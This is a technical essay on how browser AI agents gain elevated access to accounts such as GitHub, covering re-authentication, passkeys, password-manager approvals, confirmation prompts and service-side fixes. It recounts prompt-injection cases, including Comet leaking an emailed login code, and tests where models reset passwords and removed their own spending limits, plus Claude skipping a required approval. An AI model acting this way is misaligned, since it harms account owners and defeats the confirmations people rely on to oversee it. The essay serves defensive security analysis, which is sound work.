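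The missing passkey is partly a benefit for elevation. If a service accepts only a passkey for re-authentication, and the passkey can't reach the cloud browser, nobody can elevate the agent's session there. The user has to make the sensitive change in their own browser, where the passkey dialog is strong evidence that a person is present.

Passwords reach the remote machine, so users have to trust whoever runs it. Logto's *How Manus handles login state and user credentials in the Cloud Browser* contrasts this with Chrome, which runs on the user's device and protects saved passwords with the operating system's own storage. Logto sells login software and has an interest in the alternatives, but the difference is real. OpenAI says the password stays hidden from the model, but it still travels to a browser on a computer that OpenAI provides. Manus similarly promises not to collect what users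 type while they are in control. Users can't easily verify either promise.

A remote browser also connects from a data center's network address. Websites often treat these addresses as suspicious and require CAPTCHAs or extra login checks. Manus therefore recommends its other mode, My Browser, for banking and other security-sensitive accounts. My Browser works in the user's local browser and uses its existing logins. This advice is practical, but it puts the agent in a session shared with the user on the accounts where an inherited elevation window could do the most damage.

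Device-bound cookies affect copying more than handback, because another machine lacks the key needed to renew them. With *agentcookie*, a device-bound cookie works on the second Mac only for the few minutes until it needs renewal. The program's documentation recommends signing in to Google directly in Chrome on the second Mac, which gives that machine its own bound session. The user therefore still has to log in on the second machine for websites that use device-bound cookies.

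As of May 2026, few websites bound their cookies to a device. Google's own accounts were the only widespread use, and cookies from most other websites could still be copied and used on another machine. A short-lived cookie also protects less well against a thief who copies an elevated session and needs only a few minutes to add a key than against one who wants to read someone's mail for a month. As more services adopt device binding, saved profiles that move between remote machines should run into the same limit, unless the provider keeps each profile on the hardware where the user logged in.

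### Separation on the user's own computer

An agent can have its own session without a remote machine, because a second browser profile on the same computer has separate cookies. When a user turns on AI browsing in Brave, the browser creates a new profile for the agent that shares no cookies, logins or cached data with the user's regular one. The company reasons that many people are signed in to their bank and email in their main profile, and that other defenses against planted text may fail. AI browsing is still an experiment that users have to turn on, but since May 2026 it has been available in every release of the browser, not just test builds.

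A local profile avoids several drawbacks of a cloud browser. The password goes into a browser on the user's own device, and the connection comes from the user's own network. The operating system's passkey dialog should also be available, because the user is at the machine running the browser. However, the agent can work only while the computer is on.

However, Brave keeps the profile and its data after the user closes the AI browsing window, and offers it for later use. Once a user has signed in to GitHub there, the next task starts with that login unless it has expired or the user has cleared the data. Permission can therefore outlast the task even when the browser runs on the user's own computer.

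The ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser supports autofill and password managers, which make a second login easier. But ChatGPT may suggest switching to the user's regular Chrome when it already has a signed-in session, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A user in a hurry will probably accept, and the agent then has whatever elevated access Chrome has. OpenAI's discontinued Atlas browser had a logged-out mode that kept the agent separate from the user's signed-in sessions.

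Users can also give a separate browser session to an agent that was designed to share theirs. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends running Anthropic's agent in a dedicated browser profile that holds only the accounts the task requires, with test accounts instead of real ones where possible and no personal password manager unlocked. It warns that an incognito window doesn't isolate anything if the extension and the login are still available in it.

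Trail of Bits advises keeping an agent away from the user's cookies, and says the user could re-authenticate inside the agent's own browser when a task needs privileged access. The company admits that this isolation removes much of what makes such browsers convenient. But the extra login connects the user's proof of identity to the agent's task much more closely than at 10:20, because the user logs in when the task requires it and in the browser where the agent will act.

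Isolation can't help when the planted text and the valuable data are on the same website. In one attack, Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked the agent to summarize the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages and passed them on. An agent with a separate browser signed in only to Instagram would still have had all the access this attack required.

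Agents on the same machine also need to be separated from each other, and some tools that appear to do this only give them separate tabs. With agent-browser, a program that lets coding agents operate Chrome, sessions are fully isolated if each one launches its own browser. If they connect to one running Chrome instead, they are separated only by which tab they use, according to agent-browser. An agent in one tab can then use a login or elevation that the user provided for an agent in another.

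*Trust boundaries browser agents* recommends giving each agent its own Chrome process and data folder. Browser contexts, which are separate sets of cookies within one running browser, don't provide enough isolation, because any program connected to the browser's debugging interface can list the pages in every context and attach to them. The article explains that contexts exist for tests, such as a chat between two simulated users, and were never a security boundary.

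### Where the browser runs and whose session it uses

The agent's model need not run on the user's computer. BrowserMan, a commercial service, lets an agent on any machine send commands through an extension to the user's own Chrome, so the cookies never leave the user's computer. Eli's *Delegated browser access vs cookie sync*, the company's account of the design, presents this as safer than exporting cookies, and it probably does protect better against theft. It makes no difference to elevation, because the commands still run in the user's session. BrowserMan says access can be scoped and revoked, which limits what the agent may reach but doesn't change what the website treats as elevated.

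An agent's elevation depends on its column in the table. An agent in the left column inherits an elevation window that the user opened for something else, wherever the browser runs. An agent in the right column has only the elevation that someone gave its own session, though persistent cookies may carry that over from an earlier task. The row determines whether passkeys work, where the password goes, and how suspicious the connection looks to a website.

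| Where the browser runs | In the user's existing session | In a session of its own |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's computer | Gemini's auto browse, Claude in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT's Chrome plugin, Manus's My Browser, BrowserMan | Brave's AI browsing, ChatGPT's built-in browser, Atlas in logged-out mode (discontinued), a dedicated profile |
| On another machine | A second Mac with cookies copied by agentcookie | ChatGPT's cloud browser, Manus's Cloud Browser, Amazon's AgentCore Browser |

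## Who answers when a site asks for a password or code again

At 14:00 the developer asks an agent to get deployment working again. The elevation window that opened at 10:00 has closed, so GitHub requires proof of identity when the agent tries to add an SSH key. GitHub designed the prompt for a person, but GitHub can only check whether the answer is correct. A person has to act only if the agent can't get the answer another way.

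| Method | Can an agent in a shared session answer alone? | Can an agent in a separate session answer alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved password | Yes, if the password manager fills it without asking | Yes, if someone has connected a vault that releases passwords without asking |
| Code sent by email | Yes, if the mailbox is signed in | Yes, if the agent has access to the mailbox |
| Code from an authenticator app or password manager | Yes, if the agent's software holds the secret behind the codes or can fetch them | Yes, on the same condition |
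| Push notification | No, unless the agent can also operate the phone | No, unless the agent can also operate the phone |
| Passkey with a fingerprint | No | No |
| Passkey with a PIN | Only if the agent knows the PIN and can type into the system's dialog | Usually not, because the passkey is on another device |

Many services accept any of several methods, so the agent needs only one that it can complete alone. A passkey adds little protection if the same prompt also offers a password option.

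Asking for both a password and a code doesn't necessarily help. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on approvals for agents, explains that the security of two factors depends on their independence, meaning that obtaining one should give an attacker no advantage in obtaining the other. If the password is saved in the browser and the code goes to a mailbox signed in there, a thief who has learned only the password still lacks the code, but an agent in that browser can get both.

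### Saved passwords

In a shared session, the password may be saved in the browser's password manager or an extension. If the manager fills the field when the page loads, the agent only has to press the submit button. If it offers a suggestion beside the field, the agent may be able to click it.

1Password, a widely used password manager, closed this route in July 2026 with Agentic Mode, which removes the extension's suggestions and notifications from the page while a compatible agent controls the tab. Cohen and Culea (2026) explain in *1Password for Claude* that the feature works even for users who have never connected an agent to 1Password.

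If no password manager fills in the password, the user has to type it. That counts as a person acting, but some agents can read password fields, so the agent may learn the password.

A separate browser starts without saved passwords, so the user has to sign in, either by taking control of the browser or through a secure form like ChatGPT's. Developers can remove that step. In the cloud version of Browser Use, a developer can connect a 1Password service account, an account for software, and the agent then retrieves and fills credentials without anyone's involvement. Browserbase, which also runs cloud browsers for agents, instead requires the user to approve a 1Password prompt on their device.

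### Codes in the mailbox

An agent in a shared session can open the user's webmail in another tab and copy a code from it, unless its software prevents this. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Brave researchers Chaikin and Sahib showed in 2025 that an attacker could make Perplexity's Comet do this. In their demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarize a public page where the attacker had hidden instructions. Without further input from the user, Comet requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read it in the signed-in mailbox and disclosed it to the attacker, who could then take over the account.

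Brave reported the problem on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete. On August 13 the problem appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its account a week later. Further testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again and added a note to the post. The note was still there in June 2026, with no later word of a fix.

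Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, took the note to mean that Perplexity's fixes had failed, and strongly expected that nobody could build an agentic browser extension safely. Brave's demonstration gives no success rate, and an unchanged note is weak evidence about the current product. But in Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests, planted text could still mislead Comet.

The code in Brave's demonstration was for a login. A service that emails a code before a sensitive change has the same weakness, because the agent can trigger the email and then read it.

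A separate browser keeps an agent out of the user's signed-in webmail tab, but many users give the agent access to their email in another way. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had a fresh browser, no passwords and a tool for reading the user's email. The user asked only for a summary of recent messages, some of which contained planted instructions. The researchers tested ten models released between April and July 2026, running each 50 times. Five models used an emailed code at least once to reset the password of the user's Amazon account.

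In another of their tests, a payment service emailed a code to the account owner before allowing any change to an agent's spending limit. Seven of the ten models removed their own limit at least once in 50 runs, even though the system prompt told every model to ignore instructions in anything a tool returned. This count treats a model that failed once the same as one that failed every time. The attacks never succeeded against the Claude models, and the more advanced GPT and Gemini models generally resisted better than the smaller ones. Circle, which runs the payment service, has since added a warning to its documentation against giving these agents access to email.

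### Codes that software can generate

An authenticator app calculates the usual six-digit code using only the current time, counted in steps of 30 seconds, and a secret *K* that it shares with the service. Any program that has *K* can produce the right code at any moment, without the user's phone.

Browser Use's *Authentication* explains how to set this up. The user copies the secret from a password manager, or from the page where they turned on two-factor login, and puts it in the agent's settings. When the agent enters a placeholder into the code field, the software replaces it with a fresh code. The framework can also fetch codes from 1Password or read them from Gmail. These settings work both in a separate browser and in the user's own Chrome profile, which Browser Use can open if the developer chooses.

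Without such a setting, the user has to read the code from the app and enter it. The service receives the same six digits either way, so it can't tell which happened. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore distinguish users who keep their secrets to themselves from users who deliberately pass them to an agent. A code from an authenticator app is some evidence of a person only in the first case.

### Push notifications and passkeys

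Breckenridge and colleagues consider the case where everything passing between the user and the service goes through a machine the agent controls, and nobody has a secret the agent lacks. They prove that no exchange of messages can then let the service accept every genuine approval and reject every approval the agent makes up, because the agent can see whatever the user sees and send whatever the user would send. To tell them apart, the service needs something outside the agent's reach, such as a separate device.

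A push notification meets this condition when it goes to a phone that the agent can't operate, because the agent can trigger the notification but a person has to answer it. Some agents do operate phones, through the accessibility tools that help disabled users. These tools can imitate a tap on the touchscreen but not a fingerprint reading, so an app that requires a fingerprint for every approval is stronger. The researchers add that many such apps fall back on text messages or copyable code secrets when a user can't approve in the app. An agent that can reach one of these fallbacks doesn't need the phone.

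Users are also more likely to approve a push notification by mistake while an agent is working. An unexpected login request is reason for suspicion when no agent is running, but a user whose agent is working on GitHub will probably assume that a GitHub notification is part of the task. A misled agent that keeps retrying can trigger several notifications.

A passkey that requires a fingerprint is the best evidence that a person acted, unless software registered its own key during an earlier period of elevated access.

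Breckenridge and colleagues say ordinary security keys don't meet their standard because the keys have no screen. The user does touch the key, but an agent that controls the computer could show the user one request and submit another. *Approve What, Exactly?* identifies the same gap in passkeys generally.

### Chrome's permission to sign in

Gemini in Chrome asks for the user's permission before Google Password Manager signs in to a site for it. The password manager fills in the saved password, and Parker notes that the model has no direct access to it. Chrome then adds the site to a settings list titled "Gemini can sign in for you". Google says Gemini can sign in to the listed sites automatically until the user removes the permission, so one approval also covers later logins to that site. Google mentions only passwords, not one-time codes, so the user may still have to respond when a site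 asks for a code.

Google is also testing a feature that goes further by having Gemini sign in and replace a weak password. Android Authority reported in August 2026 that an early test version of Chrome had a button for this, labeled "Change it for me", but it failed with an error when the reporter tried it. OWASP advises services to require the current password before changing it, and here the password manager would supply it. But the user would have asked for that exact change, not just allowed Gemini to sign in.

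Some users have no password at a service because they log in through an account with another provider. Goto (2026), in *Intent to Experiment*, proposed a Chrome trial in which agentic browsers would log users in through such accounts. If the service also re-authenticated users this way, an open session with the provider might be enough to satisfy a re-authentication request.

### 1Password's tools for agents

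1Password and Anthropic released 1Password for Claude in July 2026. It requires a Mac and Claude's browser extension, so it works in the user's own browser. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, it is in beta on paid plans, and organizations have to turn it on for their members. A login goes as follows:

1. Claude reaches a login page and sends 1Password a request that describes what it wants to do and may include a short reason.
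2. The 1Password desktop app shows the user which saved login Claude is requesting. The user can approve it, choose another or refuse, and confirms the choice with a fingerprint.
3. The app sends the approved login, encrypted, to 1Password's browser extension.
4. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the username, password and any one-time code and submits the form. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields.
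5. Claude continues in the signed-in session.

The same approval therefore covers codes but not passkeys, which 1Password doesn't yet support in this product. If GitHub's prompt at 14:00 accepts only a passkey, the developer has to answer it.

An approval releases one login to one agent session, and a new session needs a new approval. According to 1Password, the extension holds the login in memory until Claude signals that its task is complete, the browser closes or nine hours have passed. Because the user approves the release of the login rather than each use of it, Claude may be able to have the password filled without another prompt if GitHub asks for it again later in the same task.

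In that case, GitHub's two-hour limit would do little to end the agent's access. If the developer touches the sensor at 14:00, the extension could hold the login until 23:00. An agent still working on its task could reopen the elevation window shortly before then, and it would stay open until about 01:00, eleven hours after the developer's only touch.

In October 2026 the company announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the idea to agents from other companies. McNeal (2026) reported in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* that it supported Meta's Muse and SpaceXSI's Grok Bot first, with support for ChatGPT Work and others to follow. The agent identifies itself with a digital key, and the user approves or denies its request. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the password or one-time code, then removes it from the page once the website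 accepts the login.

1Password (2026) stresses that the person gives approval on their own device. An agent in a remote browser therefore hands this step back to the person, who approves it without typing. 1Password warns that the number of approval requests may vary by integration, so the product has no single rule for how long an approval lasts.

### Whether approving a fill is re-authentication

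The makers of these tools argue that they protect the password. People who want an agent to log in often give it the password, which leaves a copy in a chat or a settings file. Anyone who finds that copy can use it from any computer until the user changes the password. With 1Password or ChatGPT's sign-in form, the model never receives the password. The 1Password extension also fills in a login only on a website that matches the saved address, so it is less likely than a hurried person to enter the login on an imitation site.

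This argument is sound, and it is a good reason to use such a tool instead of pasting passwords into a prompt. But it concerns password theft, and 1Password lists what the agent does after signing in as a risk that its product doesn't cover. A service asks for the password again during a session to check whether the account's owner is making the change. In Cohen and Culea's example, a business owner asks Claude for a revenue summary from Stripe. 1Password supplies the password and the code, and the owner gets the answer "without going through MFA" (multi-factor authentication). Stripe receives both factors as usual, although the owner has only approved a request on a Mac.

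By the four tests, approving a fill in 1Password falls short of a human act:

- **Person.** It passes, because a person touches the sensor in response to a dialog outside the web page.
- **Task.** It usually passes, because the request comes up while the agent is working. But any reason in the dialog is the agent's own wording, which 1Password treats as an unverified claim. A misled agent could write "to finish the deployment setup" in all sincerity.
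- **Action.** It fails. The dialog names a login and not a change, so the developer at 14:00 approves the use of a GitHub password without learning which SSH key it will add.
- **Expiry.** It fails, because the extension may keep the login for hours and GitHub opens a new elevation window.

Chrome's stored permission does worse because a person agrees only to the first sign-in. If Gemini later signs in to the same site under that permission, no person is involved, so the other tests cannot be applied.

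Typing the password by hand is not necessarily better. A developer who clicks "Add SSH key" knows what the password prompt is for, because they have just chosen the key. If the agent clicked instead, a developer who types the password knows no more about the key than one who touches the sensor, and has also exposed the password to the page the agent is reading. In either case, GitHub opens the same two-hour window once it receives the correct password.

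## Confirmation prompts from the agent's software

While the elevation window is open, GitHub does not prompt the user before adding another SSH key, but the agent's software still can. Most browser agents pause before some actions and ask the user whether to continue. If the developer at 10:20 had read "Add this SSH key to your account?" and clicked "Deny", the open window would have done no harm. Such a prompt can be more informative than a password prompt because it can name the key. It helps only if it appears at the right moment and the user reads it, and GitHub cannot check whether either happens.

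### What triggers a question

A fixed list of websites is the most predictable trigger for a confirmation prompt. According to Parker, Chrome has such a list, and Gemini needs the user's confirmation before it opens a listed site, such as a bank or a medical service. Chrome checks the address against the list, so planted text can't make it skip the prompt. But GitHub probably isn't on a list built around banking and medical records. Even if it were, the developer would see one prompt, before the agent opened the issues, and would approve it because the task required opening them. No second prompt would appear when the agent moved on to the key settings.

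Requiring confirmation for a fixed class of actions comes closer to covering what re-authentication protects. Under Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude must always ask about changing permission settings, granting authorizations and entering potentially sensitive information. Approving the consent page in Hossen's experiment clearly counts as granting an authorization. Adding an SSH key or inviting a member probably counts as either a permission change or an authorization, though Anthropic doesn't define these categories closely. Viewing recovery codes doesn't seem to fall under any of the three.

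The software also has to recognize which actions need confirmation. A button labeled "Continue" may grant an authorization, and the software has to work that out from the page, usually with a model. Parker acknowledges the uncertainty, writing that Gemini "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. It then either asks the user to approve a description of the action or leaves the user to perform the last step, such as clicking "Pay".

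Other products rely on a model's judgment from the start. In Brave, a second model compares the agent's proposed step with the user's request. If it detects a mismatch, Brave shows a warning that the user must answer. This can catch actions that aren't on any predefined list, but only if the model detects the mismatch. Like Chrome's User Alignment Critic, the second model doesn't read web pages directly, but Brave acknowledges that planted text can still reach it through the first model's output.

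In ChatGPT, the model doing the task decides when to ask the user for confirmation in the chat. It follows a written *confirmation policy* that OpenAI puts in the system message, the instructions placed before the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that this lets the company change the rules quickly and lets outside developers adapt them. The drawback is that if a web page misleads the model, that same model still has to decide whether to ask.

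| Product | Sites that trigger a question | Actions that trigger a question | Role of a model's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Financial sites, and some sites where every action needs approval | Changing permissions, granting authorizations, entering sensitive information | Screens each action in the automatic mode |
| Gemini in Chrome | Banking, medical and other listed sites | Signing in with a saved password, purchases, messages | Recognizes consequential actions |
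| ChatGPT | None described | Those in the confirmation policy | Applies the policy |
| Brave's AI browsing | None, by choice | None described | Flags steps that don't fit the request |

### Claude in Chrome's permission modes

Users of Claude in Chrome choose among three modes. In "Manually approve", Claude first presents a plan that lists the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude stays within it and asks again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. Despite the mode's name, the user doesn't approve every click. A plan to "read the open issues on GitHub and summarize them" wouldn't permit Claude to add a key, but a plan to "fix the deployment settings on GitHub" might seem to.

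In "Automatically approve" mode, Claude screens each action for risk and for signs of prompt injection. It blocks actions it judges unsafe, then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking at every step. In "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude doesn't pause for approval and nothing screens its actions, although Anthropic states that the three actions on Anthropic's list still need permission.

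The automatic mode is now the default in the extension's side panel for users whose panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says this covers the Max, Ultra and Team plans, with Pro to follow. So unless the developer at 10:20 has changed the setting, whether a prompt appears depends mostly on the screening and on whether Claude recognizes creating a new key as one of the three listed actions. Anthropic recommends considering the manual mode for work with real consequences.

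On sites that need approval for every action, the user can click "Allow this action" to approve a single step or "Always allow actions on this site". On GitHub, the second choice removes most later prompts, both for the issue list and for the key settings, but prompts about downloads, sensitive information and authorizations still appear.

Anthropic also prohibits some actions even if the user permits them, including purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files or messages. These prohibitions work even when the user doesn't read prompts carefully, but they rely on the model to apply them correctly. For example, the same list prohibits following instructions found in emails or web content, and a misled agent breaks that rule without recognizing that it has.

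The software may also override the user's own setting. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they set email drafting to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, Claude created a draft without asking. According to the browser's log, the software had marked the request as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm, and the test involved the chatbot's connection to Gmail, not the Chrome extension. But a model apparently treated the original request as sufficient permission, even though the user had chosen to be asked.

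The same researchers found that the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode had no setting for approving or denying actions, and that the agent opened Gmail freely. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before some actions, but users had no way to require it to ask.

### How often the agent asks

Since the first ChatGPT agent, OpenAI has measured *confirmation recall*, the share of cases calling for a confirmation in which the agent asked for one. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports an overall recall of 91.0%, about the same as for Operator, the company's earlier browser agent. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct cases as failures. Recall was higher for the most critical actions, at 100% for editing permissions and for financial transactions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

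A year later the scores had barely changed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, scored 0.98 on financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes communication and 0.93 on confirmations in general. The older GPT-5.2 had scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94. A score of 0.93 means the agent carries on without asking at about seven of every hundred points where it should ask. The newer results include no separate score for editing permissions, the earlier category most similar to adding a key or a member.

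OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often something went wrong that the user hadn't authorized, rather than how often the models asked for confirmation. OpenAI gave its models tasks in workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files or contacts. Every task could be done safely, and each model did the tasks with and without the confirmation policy in its instructions.

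| Unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented more than half of Sol's bad outcomes but made little difference for Astra, because the newer model seldom went wrong even without it. The written policy in Hossen's experiment did worse, with 7 of 10 attacks still succeeding, but that experiment tested a smaller model against planted instructions, while OpenAI's tasks mostly gave the models chances to make their own mistakes. The figures also don't show how often Astra asked for confirmation, since a model can avoid a bad outcome by choosing the right file without asking.

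OpenAI has since put Astra into *dots*, always-on agents that have their own cloud browser and start work without being prompted. In early tests, people posing as attackers found weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation. OpenAI then revised the confirmation policy, which resolved the problems in the scenarios OpenAI tested, including some where the user had told a dot never to ask permission.

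### Requiring the user to watch

Besides confirmation prompts, the first ChatGPT agent had a feature called Watch Mode. It switched on when the agent worked somewhere sensitive, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI says the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This is appealing for an elevated session because it comes close to restoring the old assumption that the person who typed the password is still at the keyboard.

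Watch Mode could detect that someone was active in the right window, but not whether they were following the agent's steps. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or rushed they are. Summarizing open issues feels safe, so the developer at 10:20 would probably be looking elsewhere.

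Having to watch the agent also conflicts with the reason for using one. OpenAI said it might revisit Watch Mode, and its newer agents are meant to work while the user is away.

### What people do when asked

Two experiments in 2026 measured how often people approve requests they should refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name are ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

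Each group of 20 saw a different kind of prompt:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Adds the exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Adds the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

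With an ordinary short prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Giving them more information helped considerably, but they took twice as long. The benefit of going from a log to a stated consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than in normal use, and people who expect nothing to be wrong may well do worse.

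The other experiment, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), used everyday errands. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions of a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that exceeded the request. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

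The first group approved 40.3% of the excessive actions, and the second approved 46.1%. The third group, who wrote their own rules, approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They mostly put off the decision when writing the rules, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140. The groups aren't fully comparable, because the third saw only the questions its own rules produced.

These percentages overstate carelessness somewhat. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which plenty of users would welcome. Without that item, the first group approved 32% of the excessive actions. A person who reads "buy a $25 lounge pass" and clicks "Allow" may also want one, particularly when the money isn't real. No user would want to approve an SSH key that an attacker supplied, but a key is harder to judge than a lounge pass because few people can recognize one from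 its fingerprint, the short code that identifies it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three user studies that participants missed small errors with large effects when they read an agent's list of steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of *Are You Sure?* (2026), a behavioral study that used realistic tasks, people are also poor at noticing when an agent has been made to act against them.

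### Brave's objection to repeated prompts

Many agents ask for permission for each site. Brave decided against this because, in its experience building browsers, repeated prompts with little information teach users to ignore warnings. It prefers to prompt only for actions that its second model flags as risky, but may reconsider after feedback from users and researchers.

There is good evidence that people avoid prompts when they can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Since the reports were all about mishaps, they don't show how common either problem is. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), 95.1% of participants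 told an agent to "always share" some kind of data at least once, though many changed their minds after the agent made mistakes. When a mistake involves a new access key, the user may not discover it until someone has used the key.

The evidence that fewer prompts make people more careful is weaker. Yan's second group answered 10 well-chosen questions instead of 18 and still approved slightly more of the excessive actions than the first group did. But the session took about 11 minutes, and the habit Brave describes presumably forms over weeks.

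The argument for confirmation prompts is that even a flawed prompt stops more unwanted actions than no prompt. Even with the least informative prompt, Hossain's participants refused 45% of the unsafe requests, and Yan's first group refused about 60% of the excessive ones. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that the check should depend on the stakes, so a log may be enough for low-risk browsing, while high-impact actions call for a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. Brave would probably agree, since it objects to prompts that appear too often and explain too little.

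Confirmation prompts suit the actions that services protect with re-authentication, because people take these actions infrequently. Someone may open hundreds of GitHub pages in a week but add a key only a few times a year, so a prompt for every new key would not be tiresome. A fixed rule should trigger the prompt, because a model that judges each case will sometimes be wrong, and an unnecessary prompt takes only a few seconds to answer.

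### What the service can't check

Suppose that at 10:20 the software shows a panel naming the key and the account, and the developer reads the question and clicks "Allow this action". The click approves a specific action in the current task, which typing a password at 10:00 did not. It is weaker evidence that the developer was the one acting, because a colleague at the developer's unlocked computer could have clicked. For Claude, the approval covers only that action, but GitHub will still accept other sensitive actions without asking for the password again until its re-authentication window closes.

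The approval is also only as exact as the panel's text, which a misled agent may have written. Hossain and colleagues therefore take the details from a separate record of what the agent is actually about to send, and check them again if anything changes after the user approves. Their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a test without human participants.

A larger weakness is what happens when no question appears. Unlike GitHub's password prompt, a confirmation exists only in the agent's software, and if the software doesn't ask, the request goes ahead. Let *q* be the probability that the agent asks before an unwanted action and *p* the probability that the user approves it anyway. The action then goes through with probability

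1 − *q*(1 − *p*).

With *q* = 0.93, from OpenAI's general score, and *p* = 0.40, from Yan's first group, the action goes through 44% of the time. If the agent always asked, that would fall only to 40%, while better prompts that brought *p* down to 0.24 would lower it to 29%. These figures are only illustrative, because the inputs come from different tests. They probably understate the risk, since OpenAI's score doesn't come from agents that a page has misled. If planted text also persuades the agent that it doesn't need to ask, *q* is zero and the action always goes through, however careful the user is.

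GitHub receives the same request whether the developer approved the action carefully, carelessly or not at all. The request contains no record of confirmation, so GitHub can't reject unconfirmed ones. It also can't distinguish a user in Claude's manual mode from one who has skipped all approvals, or from someone running an open-source agent that never asks. Claude's extension keeps a permission history that the developer can open later, but actions Claude never asked about are presumably missing from it.

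## Elevation granted by the service for one action

Instead of opening a two-hour window, GitHub could ask the developer directly about each new key and hold the request to add it until they approved. It would hold the request even if the agent's software never asked the user anything. The choice of browser wouldn't matter either, because a shared-session agent and a cloud browser both have to send the request to GitHub. The server check in Hossen's experiment worked for the same reason.

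### A new login for every sensitive action

The smallest change is to replace the elevation window with a rule that each proof of identity authorizes one stored request. Setting the window to zero would make the service reject every protected request. GLPI already saves the request that triggers its prompt and replays it afterwards. If GLPI stopped writing a new expiry time into the session record, the next protected request would trigger another prompt.

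A service that relies on a separate identity provider can do this with OpenID Connect's *max_age* field. Adding a key would go as follows:

1. The service stores the request and creates a random one-time value for it.
2. It sends the browser to the provider with *max_age* set to zero and the one-time value in a field called *nonce*.
3. The provider authenticates the user again, however recent the last login was.
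4. The provider's signed reply contains the time of authentication and the same one-time value.
5. The service checks both, adds the stored key and discards the value.

If the service checked only the time, one login could release two changes that an agent had submitted together. The one-time value prevents this because it belongs to a single stored request.

Such a rule would have kept the agent from relying at 10:20 on the password typed at 10:00. It would also stop several cloud browsers with the same saved cookies from sharing one elevation. But it doesn't guarantee that a person answers the new prompt, because some agents can get emailed codes or saved passwords. Asking more often gives users a reason to set their agents up that way. A zero window therefore needs a method that software can't complete alone, such as a passkey that requires a fingerprint.

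The action test is harder to pass because a provider's login page typically prompts the user to confirm their identity without mentioning the key. The service has identified the exact change that the login will release, but the user may not know what it is.

### Approval on another device

The user can see the change on a phone, which the agent usually can't operate. South recommends an OpenID standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), in which a program requests approval through a server instead of a page in the user's browser. The user gets the request on a phone and approves or denies it. The program can check periodically for the answer, be notified when it is ready, or receive it directly. Meanwhile, the agent can work on other parts of the task.

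CIBA lets the requesting program attach a message, which South sees as a way for agents to explain what they want to do. For elevation, the agent should not write this message, because a misled agent could write "register the production server's key" about an attacker's key, and the phone would display that text in a setting the user trusts. GitHub should start the exchange itself and write the message from the pending request. The agent's explanation could appear below, labeled as unverified.

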